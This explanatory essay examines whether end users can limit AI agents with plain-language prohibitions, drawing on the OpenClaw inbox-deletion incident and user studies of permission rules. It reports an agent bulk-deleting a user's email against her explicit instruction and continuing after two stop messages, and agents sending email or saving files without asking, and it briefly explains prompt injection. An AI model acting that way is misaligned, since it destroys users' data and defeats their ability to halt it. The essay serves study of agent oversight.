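# Can End Users Write Effective Prohibitions for AI Agents in Natural Language?

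## What is a prohibition for an agent, and what has to go right for it to work?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, which are programs that send email, edit files, browse the web or make payments. A chatbot asked about an overfull inbox only produces text, and the person reading it decides what to do, whereas an agent with access to the inbox can delete every email in it. The person an agent acts for is its end user. End users can try to limit an agent with ordinary sentences such as "don't delete anything until I say so", "don't spend more than fifty pounds" or "don't write to my boss", much as they would limit a human assistant. Whether such a sentence works depends partly on the person who writes it and partly on what happens to it before the agent acts.

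OpenClaw is a convenient example because its developers publicly document how it works and one of its failures became famous. It is an open-source agent that was released in November 2025 and was formerly called ClawdBot and Moltbot. The security news site Krebs on Security (2026) describes it as a program that runs on the user's own computer and acts without waiting for a request. It is most useful when it has access to nearly everything the user has, including their inbox, calendar, browser and chat apps. Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot can do many of the same things.

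### How an agent acts and what it reads

A language model only produces text. To let it act, a developer (the company or person that trains the model or builds the agent product) connects it to ordinary software and gives it a list of tools that describes what each one does and what inputs it takes. In a tool call, the model produces a request in the right format, such as the name of a delete tool and the identifier of one message, and the software runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the model produces a message saying that the job is done. A long job can take hundreds of calls, and the user may not watch any of them.

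The model has only text to work from. OpenClaw's documentation page *Context* lists the sources of that text for its agent: the system prompt, the conversation so far, tool calls and their results, and any attachments. The software rebuilds the system prompt for every run, and includes in it the developer's rules, the list of tools and certain files from the user's workspace folder. A user can therefore state a limit in the chat or in one of those files. The text of every email the agent opens is added to the same input, which makes prompt injection possible. In a prompt injection, a stranger plants instructions in a message or a web page, hoping that the model will follow them as if they came from the user.

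A model can take only a limited amount of text into account at one time. This limit is called the context window, and developers measure it in tokens, pieces of text that average about four characters. In a sample readout in OpenClaw's documentation, the system prompt takes up about 9,600 tokens of a 32,000-token window, or nearly a third, before the user types anything. Many models have far larger windows, but a large inbox could still fill one.

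When the context window fills, OpenClaw uses compaction, replacing the older part of the conversation with a summary and keeping the recent messages as they are. Other products do the same. An agent tool from the software company Docker compacts long sessions automatically, and a user who turns this off risks running into the limit. Workspace files are not summarised, because OpenClaw inserts them afresh each time. By default, though, the software cuts each file at 12,000 characters, and a rule in the part it cuts never reaches the model.

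### Prohibitions and requirements, advice and enforcement

A prohibition is an instruction not to do something, and a requirement is an instruction to do something. Some papers call them omission and commission constraints. An agent can often meet a requirement by acting once, and the user can check that it has. But it has to follow a prohibition at every step, and doing so produces nothing for the user to see. If a requirement drops out of the context window, the user will probably notice that some work is unfinished, but if a prohibition drops out, the agent keeps working and there is no sign of a problem until it does what was forbidden.

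Longer jobs give an agent more chances to break a rule. If it keeps the rule with probability *p* at each step where it could break it, and the steps are independent, it keeps the rule over all *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. Shyamal Anadkat, a former engineer at OpenAI, made a related point about accuracy to Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*. He said that a system that gets 95% of its steps right becomes chaotic over twenty steps. The chance of getting all twenty right is about 36%. For a rule about deletion in an inbox of 500 messages, even 99.9% per message gives only about 61% for the whole job. Independence is a crude assumption, because an agent that has lost a rule will tend to break it repeatedly, while one that has the rule in plain view may never break it. The formula gives a reason to expect trouble on long jobs, but how often agents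 actually cross a stated limit has to be measured.

An instruction's grammar doesn't reliably show whether it is a requirement or a prohibition. "Confirm before acting" is phrased as a requirement, but its purpose is to forbid unconfirmed action. It is also a standing rule, which the user sets before the agent starts and intends to cover later actions that nobody has listed yet. With an approval prompt, by contrast, the software pauses mid-task so the user can allow or refuse one particular action.

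The most important distinction here is between advisory and enforced rules. A sentence in the chat or in a workspace file is advisory because the model reads it and may or may not follow it. An enforced rule is checked by software outside the model before an action runs. In a read-only session, for instance, OpenClaw leaves out its own tools for editing and writing files, and an entry that denies a tool always overrides one that permits it. If the model still requests an edit, the file does not change.

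In OpenClaw's security documentation, as of May 2026, the developers called guardrails in the system prompt "soft guidance only" and wrote that hard enforcement comes from tool policy, command approval, lists of who may contact the agent, and sandboxing (running the tools in an isolated environment). They were discussing prompt injection, but a user's own rules also reach the model as text, so the remark seems to apply equally to those rules.

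Enforcement was available, but much of it was off by default. In May 2026 the agent could, by default, run commands on the user's computer without approval prompts, and sandboxing was optional. The developers described the lack of prompts as a deliberate choice for a trusted single user. By November 2026, OpenClaw's *Security* described the product's defaults as conservative, though its examples concern who can reach the agent more than what the agent may do for its owner. James Wilson, technology editor of the security programme Risky Business, told Krebs on Security that he would not be comfortable using such agents without isolating them first. He thought that a lot of people just install them on a laptop and let them run.

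### Summer Yue's inbox

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue posted on X that her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her email against her instructions. Yue was a director of alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, at Meta's superintelligence lab. The agent was already archiving old mail from other accounts at her request, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. She then asked it to "check this inbox too and suggest what you would archive or delete", and added "don't action until I tell you to" in the same message, according to her posts quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The agent began deleting messages in bulk. Yue told it to stop, twice and in different words, without effect. She could not halt it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini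 hosting it and killed the processes.

Accounts differ on how much mail the agent deleted. Goldman reports that it deleted the entire inbox and Windows Central reports that it deleted hundreds of messages, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt. Even the attempt was overreach, meaning an action the user had not authorised, whether or not it did harm.

Yue attributed the failure to compaction. The same workflow had behaved well for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to fill the context window, and she wrote that the agent "lost my original instruction" when it summarised. This is plausible, since her instruction was in the chat, which OpenClaw summarises. But it is her own diagnosis, and the press accounts are based on her posts.

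Two questions remain. The first is whether other instructions, telling the agent to be proactive, made it continue, as one X user suggested. Yue replied that she had already deleted all of those she could find from its files, but that she might have missed one and had not worked this part out. The second is why the stop messages failed. Compaction does not obviously explain this, because it keeps recent messages intact, at least according to OpenClaw's documentation (the February version may have behaved differently). The messages may have waited in a queue while the run went on, or the model may have read them and continued anyway. Tom's Hardware adds that readers told Yue a plain "stop" is hard-coded into OpenClaw. If they were right, "stop" alone would have triggered software that halts the agent, while a longer message went to the model, which could disregard it.

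Afterwards the agent apologised and wrote her rule into its memory file. This was an improvement because text in the file survives compaction, but the rule was still advisory.

### Five conditions

For a prohibition to do its job, five things have to hold:

1. The user knows what to forbid.
2. The words say it.
3. The rule covers the case that arises.
4. The agent still has the rule when it acts, and reads it as the user meant it.
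5. The agent obeys, or something stops it.

Yue did the writer's part well. She foresaw that an agent sorting her mail might throw some of it away, and she chose a broad enough word. "Action" covers archiving as well as deleting, whereas "don't delete" would have let the agent move everything into a folder that empties itself after thirty days. Her rule clearly prohibited bulk deletion in that inbox. By her account, the agent later lost the rule. Tom's Hardware compares compaction to the lossy compression of a photograph, which suggests that a less exact version of the order may have survived. In either case, the model no longer had the sentence she wrote, and no software check blocked the deletions.

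An enforced rule, such as a check on the delete tool, would have worked the same way whether or not the model retained or obeyed the user's sentence. Someone would still have to know what to forbid, say it and foresee the cases it should cover, and someone would have to turn the sentence into a setting.

A prohibition works only if all five conditions hold. If each had a 90% chance of holding once the earlier ones had, the prohibition would work about 59% of the time. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why better wording has a limited effect. Even a perfect sentence does not make the later conditions more likely to hold.

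An easy way to satisfy all five conditions is to forbid everything. Read-only access would have protected Yue's mail and still let the agent make its suggestions. But it would also have kept the agent from carrying out the suggestions she approved, and applying it to all her accounts would have ended the archiving she wanted. A prohibition therefore counts as effective only if all five conditions hold and the agent can still do the work the user wanted.

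Yue's trouble does not by itself show that users lack the skill to write prohibitions, because she is an expert and her sentence was a good one. Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, came close to generalizing from Yue to everyone else at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Crawford said if Meta's head of safety has problems, then everyone should be asking how to make sure that these systems are hardened and rigorously tested. That seems a fair demand to make of developers, but Yue's case is weaker as evidence about users.

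Yue's mistake was about where a particular product keeps its text, and someone can write perfectly clear instructions without knowing that. She called it a "rookie mistake", and several commenters agreed, arguing that an instruction left in the main chat was bound to get lost eventually. But she was not careless in the usual sense. She first tried the workflow for weeks on a small inbox, which is more than many people would do, but a small inbox could not reveal a fault that appears only when the context window fills up. Someone without her training would be at least as exposed to that fault, and might also be worse at seeing what could go wrong and ruling it out in words, both of which she did well.

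## What limits do people without technical training set for an agent?

Summer Yue's instruction came from an expert. To study how other people limit an agent, Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 participants supervise an agent in three ways, including by setting rules for it in advance. Yan recruited US residents through UserTesting, a platform that pays people to try out digital products, and excluded anyone working in the software industry. Yan did no other screening, so a few participants may have known how to program. Yan preregistered the study, fixing the outcomes, exclusions and statistical models before collecting the data.

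### One scripted day

Every participant followed the same simulated day, with inbox and calendar in the morning, a journey to the airport in the afternoon, and leftover tasks from the trip in the evening. The agent attempted 18 actions. Eleven served the goals Yan had set for the day, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport or sending an RSVP to a dinner host. The other seven were overreach that nobody had asked for. The agent tried to call the airport, buy $12 of travel insurance, buy a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old work timesheet, post publicly that the user was travelling, read the user's bank transactions, and read their private messages.

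The 34 people in the approval group allowed or refused every action themselves. For the 44 in the review group, a language model had sorted the actions beforehand, letting eight run and referring ten to the participant, including all seven that were overreach. The 35 people in the rules group set four standing rules before the day began, on spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. For each rule they picked "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never", which Yan shortens to allow, ask and never. Five actions outside these categories, such as searching the inbox, ran automatically.

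The problem Yue ran into could not occur in this set-up, because the software applied every rule exactly as the participant had set it. No rule could drop out of a context window, and no model could fail to follow one. Any failure had to come from the rules people chose or from how they responded when the software prompted them.

The rules group blocked the least overreach, at 39.6%, compared with 59.6% in the approval group and 53.9% in the review group. After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan estimated that the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the approval group (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the review group (3.2 to 25.8). That is about 1.4 and 1.0 more unrequested actions going through per person, respectively. Yan then applied a strict correction for multiple comparisons, a check added after the fact. The difference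 from the approval group remained statistically significant (adjusted p = 0.009), but the difference from the review group narrowly did not (p = 0.068). Most of the required actions went ahead in all three groups.

The rules did not clearly save time either. Participants who had set them saw an average of 10.9 approval prompts instead of 18, but setting the rules also took time. The net saving over the approval group was about 13 seconds, with an interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. Yan expects the saving to grow over longer use because people set the rules only once, and that seems right. Still, the preregistered tests did not support either the prediction that rules would save time or the prediction that they would fit participants' earlier preferences better than automated review did.

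### How the overreach got through

The 35 participants in the rules group wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen participants chose "ask" for all four categories.

The 35 participants each faced seven overreach actions, for a total of 245. "Ask" rules sent 199 of these back to the participants, who approved 133 and refused 66. "Allow" rules let another 15 run, and "never" rules blocked the remaining 31. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, 133 (90%) were approved by a participant who had looked at a description of the action. All but two participants approved at least one.

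The "never" rules worked as intended but also blocked 11 actions that the day's goals required. Yan's counts imply that all 11 were blocked by the six "never" rules in categories other than private data, which also stopped 11 overreach actions, while the ten rules for private data stopped 20 overreach actions and no required ones.

People in the rules group also approved a larger share of the prompts they saw than the other participants in Yan's study did, as the table shows.

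| Unrequested action | Approval group | Review group | Rules group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 (88%) | 37 of 44 (84%) | 31 of 31 (100%) |
| Buy $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) | 22 of 44 (50%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 12 of 34 (35%) | 16 of 44 (36%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35%) | 18 of 44 (41%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
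| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 (21%) | 13 of 44 (30%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) | 17 of 44 (39%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 (35%) | 19 of 44 (43%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| All seven | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 of 308 (46%) | 133 of 199 (67%) |

These percentages are not quite comparable. Participants who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts in it, and they were probably the most inclined to refuse, so the prompts went to a more permissive set of participants. But this can't fully explain the rules group's higher approval rate. Even if participants would have refused, when prompted, every action settled by an "allow" or "never" rule, the rules group would have approved 133 of 245, or 54%, which is still more than either of the other groups.

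Yan did not collect reasons, so it is unclear why they were more permissive. The number of prompts is unlikely to explain it, since the review group saw about as many (10 on average). People who have set rules may feel they have already dealt with the danger and relax when a prompt appears, but this is a guess.

### How far the result can be trusted

Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more people for the rules group alone because it was smaller. Because these later participants were not part of the original random assignment, Yan repeated the analysis on the first 100 submissions, which left 94 people after exclusions and only 16 in the rules group. The rules group's shortfall was slightly larger in this analysis, at 25.0 points against the approval group and 19.0 against the review group, and both intervals still excluded zero. The extra participants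 did not create the result, although 16 people is a small sample.

It is harder to tell what about the rules design caused the weaker protection, because the three designs differed in when people decided, how much each decision covered and which actions came back to them. The experiment therefore does not show that writing rules in itself makes people careless. The day was also imaginary, with no real bank account or money at stake. This was true for every group, so it doesn't obviously explain the differences between them, but the absolute rates could be quite different if the $25 were the participants' own.

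Another problem is that Yan counts an action as overreach if the assigned task did not call for it, whatever the participant thinks of it. Someone who reads "add $12 travel insurance" and clicks "allow" has arguably authorised the insurance. The call to the airport, which nearly everyone approved, seems more like initiative than overreach. The difference between the groups remains when the call is excluded. The approval group approved 66 of its other 204 prompts (32%), and the rules group approved 102 of its other 168 (61%).

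Some approvals went against what people had said they wanted. Before the task, every participant answered eight short questions about whether an assistant should do certain things automatically, ask first or never do them. In the rules group, 56 of the prompts for overreach actions matched a question that the same person had answered with "never". Participants approved 24 of these, and 17 of the 35 participants did so at least once. They may have had good reasons, since "an optional add-on" is easier to refuse in the abstract than a $12 policy for a trip about to start. Even so, a stated "never" gave only moderate protection when the user had left the decision open.

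Participants did not seem to notice the difference in protection. All three groups reported a high sense of control. None of Yan's five ratings, which also covered effort, uncertainty and understanding, differed reliably between the rules group and the others. Users' satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether their limits are working.

### Could people not commit, or were the categories too coarse?

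Yan describes the result as a gap between expressing a preference and committing to a rule. People who choose "ask" express a wish to decide case by case without setting a rule, and the option looks more cautious than it is because it appears between "allow" and "never" on the screen. On this reading, people are unwilling or unable to commit to rules in advance, and better menus would not help much.

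The private-data category is the best evidence for this. Both actions in it were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without blocking any legitimate action. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", ten chose "never" and two chose "allow", and 36 of the 70 attempts to read private data succeeded. Participants could not have known that "never" would block only overreach, and someone who thinks an assistant might one day need to check a bank balance has a reason not to choose it.

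The categories may instead have been too coarse for anyone to commit to. A single rule on spending had to cover a ride the user needed as well as insurance and a lounge pass they had not asked for. A limit on the amount would not have separated them, because the ride cost more than either of the unrequested purchases. The seven overreach actions differed from the others in that nobody had requested them, and the menu had no option for ruling out unrequested actions. An ordinary sentence such as "don't do anything I haven't asked for" covers all seven. It is unclear whether software could apply such a sentence reliably, but the model in the review group, which knew the assigned task, referred all seven to the user along with only three of the required actions.

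The eight preliminary questions allow a rough comparison of these readings. Each category had two questions, so each of the 140 rules follows two earlier answers from the same person. The two answers differed in 66 cases, and 53 of these became "ask" rules. Both answers were "ask" in 52 cases, and 51 of these became "ask" rules. In the remaining 22 cases, the person had given the same firm answer twice, but only 11 of these became the matching rule. By subtraction, another ten became "ask".

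Of the 114 "ask" rules, 53 came from people whose own answers did not fit a single rule, 51 from people who had wanted to be asked in both examples, and ten from people who had a consistent view but backed away from it. Those ten are the clearest failures to commit. They are few, but they make up almost half of the cases in which committing should have been easy. Two questions per category cannot establish much about anyone's preferences, and three of the four pairs set a requested or harmless action against an intrusive one, which made split answers likely. Still, coarse categories seem to explain more of the "ask" rules than a failure to act on settled preferences does. The counts are less informative about the 51 rules from people who wanted to be asked both times, since those people may simply like being asked.

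People seem to give more standing answers when the questions are more specific. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people online and showed them scenarios in which an assistant would share particular data with a particular tool. Participants could answer yes or no for that occasion, or give a standing answer of "always" or "never". They gave a standing answer 44.5% of the time, whereas 18.6% of the rules in Yan's study were standing rules. Telling participants that they were training an assistant may have contributed to the higher share.

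However, nearly all of the extra commitment took the form of permission. Participants chose "always" 33.8% of the time and "never" 10.7%, and the latter is close to the 11.4% of Yan's rules that were prohibitions. One reason is that most requests were for data that the task needed. When participants correctly judged that the data was unnecessary, they chose "never" 41.4% of the time. When they wrongly believed that it was necessary, they shared it in about 78% of cases. People can evidently commit to a prohibition when the case is concrete and they can see that the agent doesn't need the data, but they often misjudge whether the agent needs it.

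Software practitioners draw similarly fine distinctions. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), they found the same permission acceptable or unacceptable depending on its scope, the task and the environment, and some wanted an agent to stay within a particular folder. It would be surprising if people without technical training could judge permissions by type alone when professionals do not.

One remedy is to build rules from users' individual decisions. Yan suggests that software could notice repeated approvals for messages to one person and offer a rule for that recipient only. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar system, ConLeash, which lets a user who receives a prompt permit similar actions within a stated boundary, such as reading files in one folder. The 16 participants chose a standing permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3%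 when the only standing option covered everything a tool could do. This supports the view that people will set standing rules if the options are narrow enough, though the rules here were again permissions, not prohibitions.

A rule drawn from one case may not suit the next. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) compares six permission assistants, programs that handle an agent's requests with varying amounts of help from the user. One of them turns a single decision into a broader rule, and Yan reports that such a rule did not always fit later cases. Brigham and colleagues also found that user input could greatly strengthen privacy and security, and that no single design was best in every context. However, the requests in the evaluation were answered by three synthetic responders, programs standing in for users, rather than by people. The results therefore show how the designs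 perform if users behave as the researchers assumed. They don't show whether real users would commit to a rule or notice that it had stopped fitting.

### Limits that people discover afterwards

In both Yan's and Wu's studies, the researchers named the kinds of things that might need a limit. Outside a study, users have to think of these themselves, and they may notice some limits only when an agent crosses them. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) call the resulting dissatisfaction "delegation regret" in *Assistant or Actor?*. The user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without permission.

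Pochampally and colleagues had 20 students carry out five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, the agent that Yue used, in a controlled environment with a test email account. In one task, the agent drafted an email to a professor and sent it. Most participants rated the email adequate or good, but all 20 objected that the agent had sent it without asking for confirmation. On a five-point scale, they rated their wish for the agent to ask first at 4.65 on average, compared with averages between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four tasks. The average was lowest for the task with the highest stakes, picking the right version of an assignment to submit, where the agent only gave advice and the student could still check it. The researchers suggest that the wish for confirmation depends on whether an action is irreversible and visible to others, but they acknowledge that the tasks differed in too many ways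 to be sure.

Being visible to others does not seem to be enough for people to prohibit an action, since many of Yan's participants let the agent telephone an airport. The public post about travelling, which reveals something about the user to an unlimited audience, had the lowest approval rate in all three groups.

The word "unauthorised" does not quite fit the email, because the task was to draft and send it. One student acknowledged having told OpenClaw to send the message but still thought it should have stopped for a review. These students had a limit in mind that they had not stated and that the instruction contradicted. In another task, eight of the 20 were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule as a file in their folder, and it is hard for users to forbid an action they do not know the agent might take.

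All the participants were computer science undergraduates, so the study provides little direct evidence about people without technical training, although there is no obvious reason they would anticipate more. After every task, the researchers also asked whether the agent should have asked before acting, which may have encouraged participants to complain that it hadn't.

The students wanted a confirmation step but did not get one. It would have been useful, because it would have let them fix the email. Most of Yan's rules group also asked for confirmation prompts, but when the group got them, it approved two thirds of the overreach they showed. How strongly people want a prompt does not reliably predict how often they will use it to refuse.

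### The missing test of written limits

Participants in Yan's study chose one of three options for categories that Yan had already worded, without writing any sentences themselves. The study therefore tested whether people will commit to limits but left open whether they can express them. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested a live agent under limits that people without technical training wrote in their own words.

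Some existing systems would allow such a study. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, some of which accept a user's policy in plain language. They surveyed the proposals and walked through the commercial agents themselves, so the paper shows what policies are possible but not which ones users actually write. Participants in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) wrote plain-language instructions for an agent, but the examples are about its manner, such as asking at most two clarifying questions or being energetic and kind.

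A small part of the ConLeash study comes closest to the missing test. Li and colleagues asked their 16 participants to type a limit for each of three tasks. A real agent then did the tasks while ConLeash enforced those limits. Some participants wrote prohibitions, such as never accessing files outside a project folder. Others wrote allow-lists, such as sending email only to addresses at one company. The software correctly translated and enforced 45 of the 48 limits. The three failures came from two people whose wording was too vague, as in "don't touch my photos". A human assistant could probably follow that instruction, but for software it has to specify which files are the photos and whether looking at one counts as touching it.

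The 94% success rate is encouraging, but the participants were not typical end users. Li and colleagues recruited them through departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn, and nine of the 16 used AI agents at least daily. More importantly, the task descriptions specified what to protect. One identified a private tax document that the agent must not read, another identified a journal and an unfinished blog post, and the shopping task prohibited checking out without permission. Participants only had to put these limits into words. People who had to recognize for themselves that a tax document was at risk might have written different limits or none at all.

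## How well did people write rules for earlier software?

For about twenty years, researchers have measured how well people write rules for software, such as who can open a file, who can see a photo and when the heating should come on. In nearly all of these studies, the software applied the rules exactly as written, so any wrong result came from the person, the notation or the interface. The studies are therefore evidence about human ability, which has presumably not changed much since, but not about how current models treat instructions.

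Someone writing a rule can make three kinds of error. Suppose a parent wants to keep a child off the computer after 9 pm. The parent makes an error of intention if they forget that homework sometimes runs late and would have allowed for it on reflection. They make an error of expression if they type 9 am instead of 9 pm. They make an error of prediction if they enter the right hour but wrongly assume that the software will also end a session that is already open. Most laboratory studies give participants a goal and check whether they reach it, so these studies can detect errors of expression and prediction but not errors of intention.

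### Permissions for files

Windows XP let a computer's owner attach rules to a file, each allowing or denying a person or group some kind of access. The system combined these rules to determine the effective permissions, which are what it actually permitted. Maxion and Reeder found in *Improving User-Interface Dependability through Mitigation of Human Error* (2005) that people often set permissions wrongly, and did much better with an interface that displayed the effective permissions.

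CERIAS's *Expandable Grids*, a project page from a security research centre at Purdue University, describes a Windows screen that appears to show that a user called Wesley can read a file but not write to it. In fact he can write to it, because he belongs to a group that has write access, and the group's rule is on a different screen. Many people in the project's user studies misread this policy, wrongly predicting the effect of rules that were already in place.

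An Expandable Grid shows access rules in a table of people against files instead of a list, with green squares for allowed access and red squares for denied access. Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2008) tested it with 36 participants in *Expandable grids for visualizing and authoring computer security policies*, and it far outperformed the Windows interface. The participants were engineering undergraduates, according to *Visualization*, a set of lecture slides by Endert (2009). The grid also came with a new method for settling conflicts between rules, so the team ran another study to find out which of the two changes had helped, as Bauer (2009) explains in *Why Usability Can't Be Just Skin Deep*.

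One task in that second study shows how a conflict arises. Jana, a teaching assistant, needs to read and edit a handout. She belongs to two groups, one with a rule that allows access to the handout and one with a rule that denies it. When rules for different people or groups conflict over the same file, Windows applies the denial, so Jana cannot open it. The obvious repair, adding a rule that allows Jana access by name, fails because the group's denial overrides that rule too, even though her screen then shows that she may read and write the file. To let her in, the rule author must either delete the group's denial, which could open the file to other members, or remove Jana from the group, which may affect her access to other files.

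In *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability*, Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2009) proposed that when two rules conflict, the more specific one should win, with denial winning only when neither is more specific overall. A rule naming Jana then beats a rule about her group, so the obvious repair works. They tested this method with 54 students from technical subjects who used computers daily but had never been system administrators. Each had about ten minutes of training and used one of three combinations of interface and method, with 18 students per combination. The table shows how many completed each of the six conflict tasks correctly.

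| Task | What the author had to achieve | Grid, specific rule wins | Grid, Windows method | Windows interface and method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | Keep one person's access after he joins a group that lacks it | 56% | 6% | 0% |
| Kent | Make a group's denial override one person's existing access | 50% | 88% | 78% |
| Lance | Deny one person a file that his group may open | 94% | 39% | 0% |
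| Adria | Allow access in a conflict like Lance's | 61% | 83% | 39% |
| Jana | Allow one person access that a group rule denies | 89% | 11% | 44% |
| Pablo | The same as Jana, with other names and files | 72% | 22% | 39% |
| All six | | 70% | 42% | 33% |

Overall, the grid improved accuracy by about 8 percentage points, and the new method added another 29. The Jana results show that a better display was not enough, because people could see that a rule had failed without knowing how to fix it. With the grid and the Windows method, Jana's squares stayed red when participants clicked on them, showing that she was still locked out, but only two of the 18 participants finished the task correctly.

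The Kent and Lance tasks are the most relevant to prohibitions because the aim in both was to deny access. In each, participants did best with a method in which the denial took precedence by default. For Kent, this was the Windows method. When a specific permission could override a general prohibition, half of the participants failed to block access that they should have blocked. Such mistakes are also harder to discover outside a laboratory, because people with too much access have no reason to complain, as Jana did when she was locked out.

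Reeder and colleagues chose tasks that contained conflicts, so these error rates don't measure how often people make mistakes with everyday permissions. We don't know how often each kind of conflict arises in practice, or how much the new method would help. The participants were more technical than most end users, which makes their difficulties more worrying.

### Privacy settings on Facebook

*A Study of Privacy Settings Errors in an Online Social Network* (Madejski, Johnson and Bellovin) compared people's real Facebook settings with what they wanted, because students in a laboratory have little reason to care who can open an imaginary handout. In late 2010, 65 students at Columbia University filled in a table of twelve topics, such as alcohol, religion and family, against four audiences ranging from friends to strangers. For each combination, they marked whether they wanted to show the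 material, wanted to hide it or did not mind. Software then searched their profiles for keywords on each topic, checked who could see the matching items and asked the students to confirm each apparent mismatch.

All 65 students confirmed at least one mismatch, with an average of 18 each. Of the 1,191 confirmed mismatches, 778 exposed something the student had wanted to hide, and the rest hid something the student had wanted to show. Yet 95% of the students had said beforehand that their settings reflected their attitude to privacy. People in Yan's study of agents also felt in control when their limits were not working.

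Madejski and colleagues concluded that Facebook's basic privacy mechanism was probably beyond repair. Their method may have made it look somewhat worse than it was, because the students stated their wishes by topic, while Facebook organised its settings by type of item, such as photos or status updates. Facebook had no setting for hiding everything about alcohol from strangers, so a student who wanted this would have had to check posts one by one. An ordinary sentence can express the wish easily, so natural language could remove this kind of expression error.

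The difference between topics and item types cannot be the whole explanation, though. Madejski and colleagues describe a May 2011 study in which Liu and colleagues asked Facebook users to name the ideal audience for ten particular photos. The actual settings differed from the stated ideal for 63% of the photos. In a 2006 survey of 209 users, Acquisti and Gross found that 77% knew how visible their profiles were. But that survey asked only about awareness, and Facebook had fewer kinds of content and fewer settings then. Knowing what strangers can see is also easier than making a whole profile match one's wishes.

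It is less clear how much the students cared. They planned to do nothing about 76% of the confirmed mismatches, and only 58% of the students said they would act on even one. Correcting old posts is tedious, which may explain some of this. But some students who wanted to hide a whole topic may not have minded sharing the actual post once they saw it. If so, their settings were closer to what they wanted than their answers in the table were, and the error was in the intention they stated. A sentence such as "never show strangers anything about alcohol" would have recorded the same overly broad wish.

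Warning people about their mistakes may not help much either. Egelman, Oates and Krishnamurthi (2011), in *Oops, I Did it Again*, gave Facebook users realistic scenarios that called for policies the site's settings could not express. Alerting participants to potential errors was ineffective, but they made significantly fewer errors when the researchers also gave them choices. This fits the Jana results, in which participants could see the problem but needed a working fix.

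### Policies in ordinary words

If settings and menus prevent people from saying what they mean, letting them write sentences might help. Researchers at IBM tried this with SPARCLE, a prototype tool for turning an organisation's written privacy policy into rules that software could check. For *Designing Natural Language and Structured Entry Methods for Privacy Policy Authoring*, Karat, Karat and colleagues (2005) recruited 36 employees of a large IT company who had never written a privacy policy. They wrote rules for scenarios in health care, government and banking. Each scenario described five or six rules, and each rule had to state who could use which information, what they could do with it and for what purpose. One rule in each scenario also needed a condition, such as the customer's agreement, and one needed an obligation, such as deleting the data after a year.

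Participants first wrote rules in any form they liked. They then did two similar tasks, one with a guide to the parts of a rule beside the text box and one in which they chose the parts from lists. Their free text contained about 42% of the required elements, compared with 75% with the guide and 80% with the lists. Writing with the guide took 814 seconds on average, compared with 992 with the lists.

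Since all participants began with free text, some of the improvement may have come from practice. Karat and colleagues attribute most of it to the methods, because participants received no feedback between tasks. That seems plausible given the size of the difference, but varying when participants did the free-text task would have settled the question.

The scenarios stated the rules, so participants did not have to think of them. They scored low with free text mainly because they expressed the rules poorly, even though they could use ordinary language. They left out or misstated details the software needed, and a short reminder of what to include recovered much of the loss. However, the scoring was strict. If someone writes that nurses may read patients' records, a human colleague will assume the purpose is treatment, but the scoring gave no credit for an unstated purpose. A language model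 can make the same assumption, which helps when the assumption is right.

Designing tools to help people write policies is also difficult. *Evaluating Assistance of Natural Language Policy Authoring* (2008) reports that an interface built for this purpose did not fit the process people actually followed.

Another approach is to restrict the language. A controlled natural language is a subset of a language such as English, usually with a limited set of sentence patterns that a program can parse. Shi and Chadwick describe one for novices in *A Controlled Natural Language Interface for Authoring Access Control Policies*. It accepts sentences such as "Guests can read the company profile" if the user has already declared that guests are a role and the company profile is a file. The program drops any sentence it can't parse.

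All of the rules in Shi and Chadwick's examples grant permission. This makes sense for PERMIS, one of the access-control systems their program generated policies for, because PERMIS refuses any access that no rule allows. If the program fails to understand a sentence and drops it, somebody who should have access may be locked out. In a system that allowed everything no rule forbade, dropping "nobody may delete my photos" would leave the photos unprotected unless the rule's author noticed. Dropping a sentence is therefore more dangerous when it is a prohibition.

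In 2008, Inglesant, Sasse and colleagues tested a controlled language for writing policies in PERMIS, a permission system, in *Expressions of Expertness*. They first interviewed 45 people who used or managed shared scientific computing, then tested the language with 17 target users. These users understood the syntax easily and were not daunted by having to type their policies. But some of the language's strict requirements caused trouble, and users did not always grasp the subtleties of the underlying permission system. The researchers concluded that the language was not sufficient on its own and should work together with the editor's other displays.

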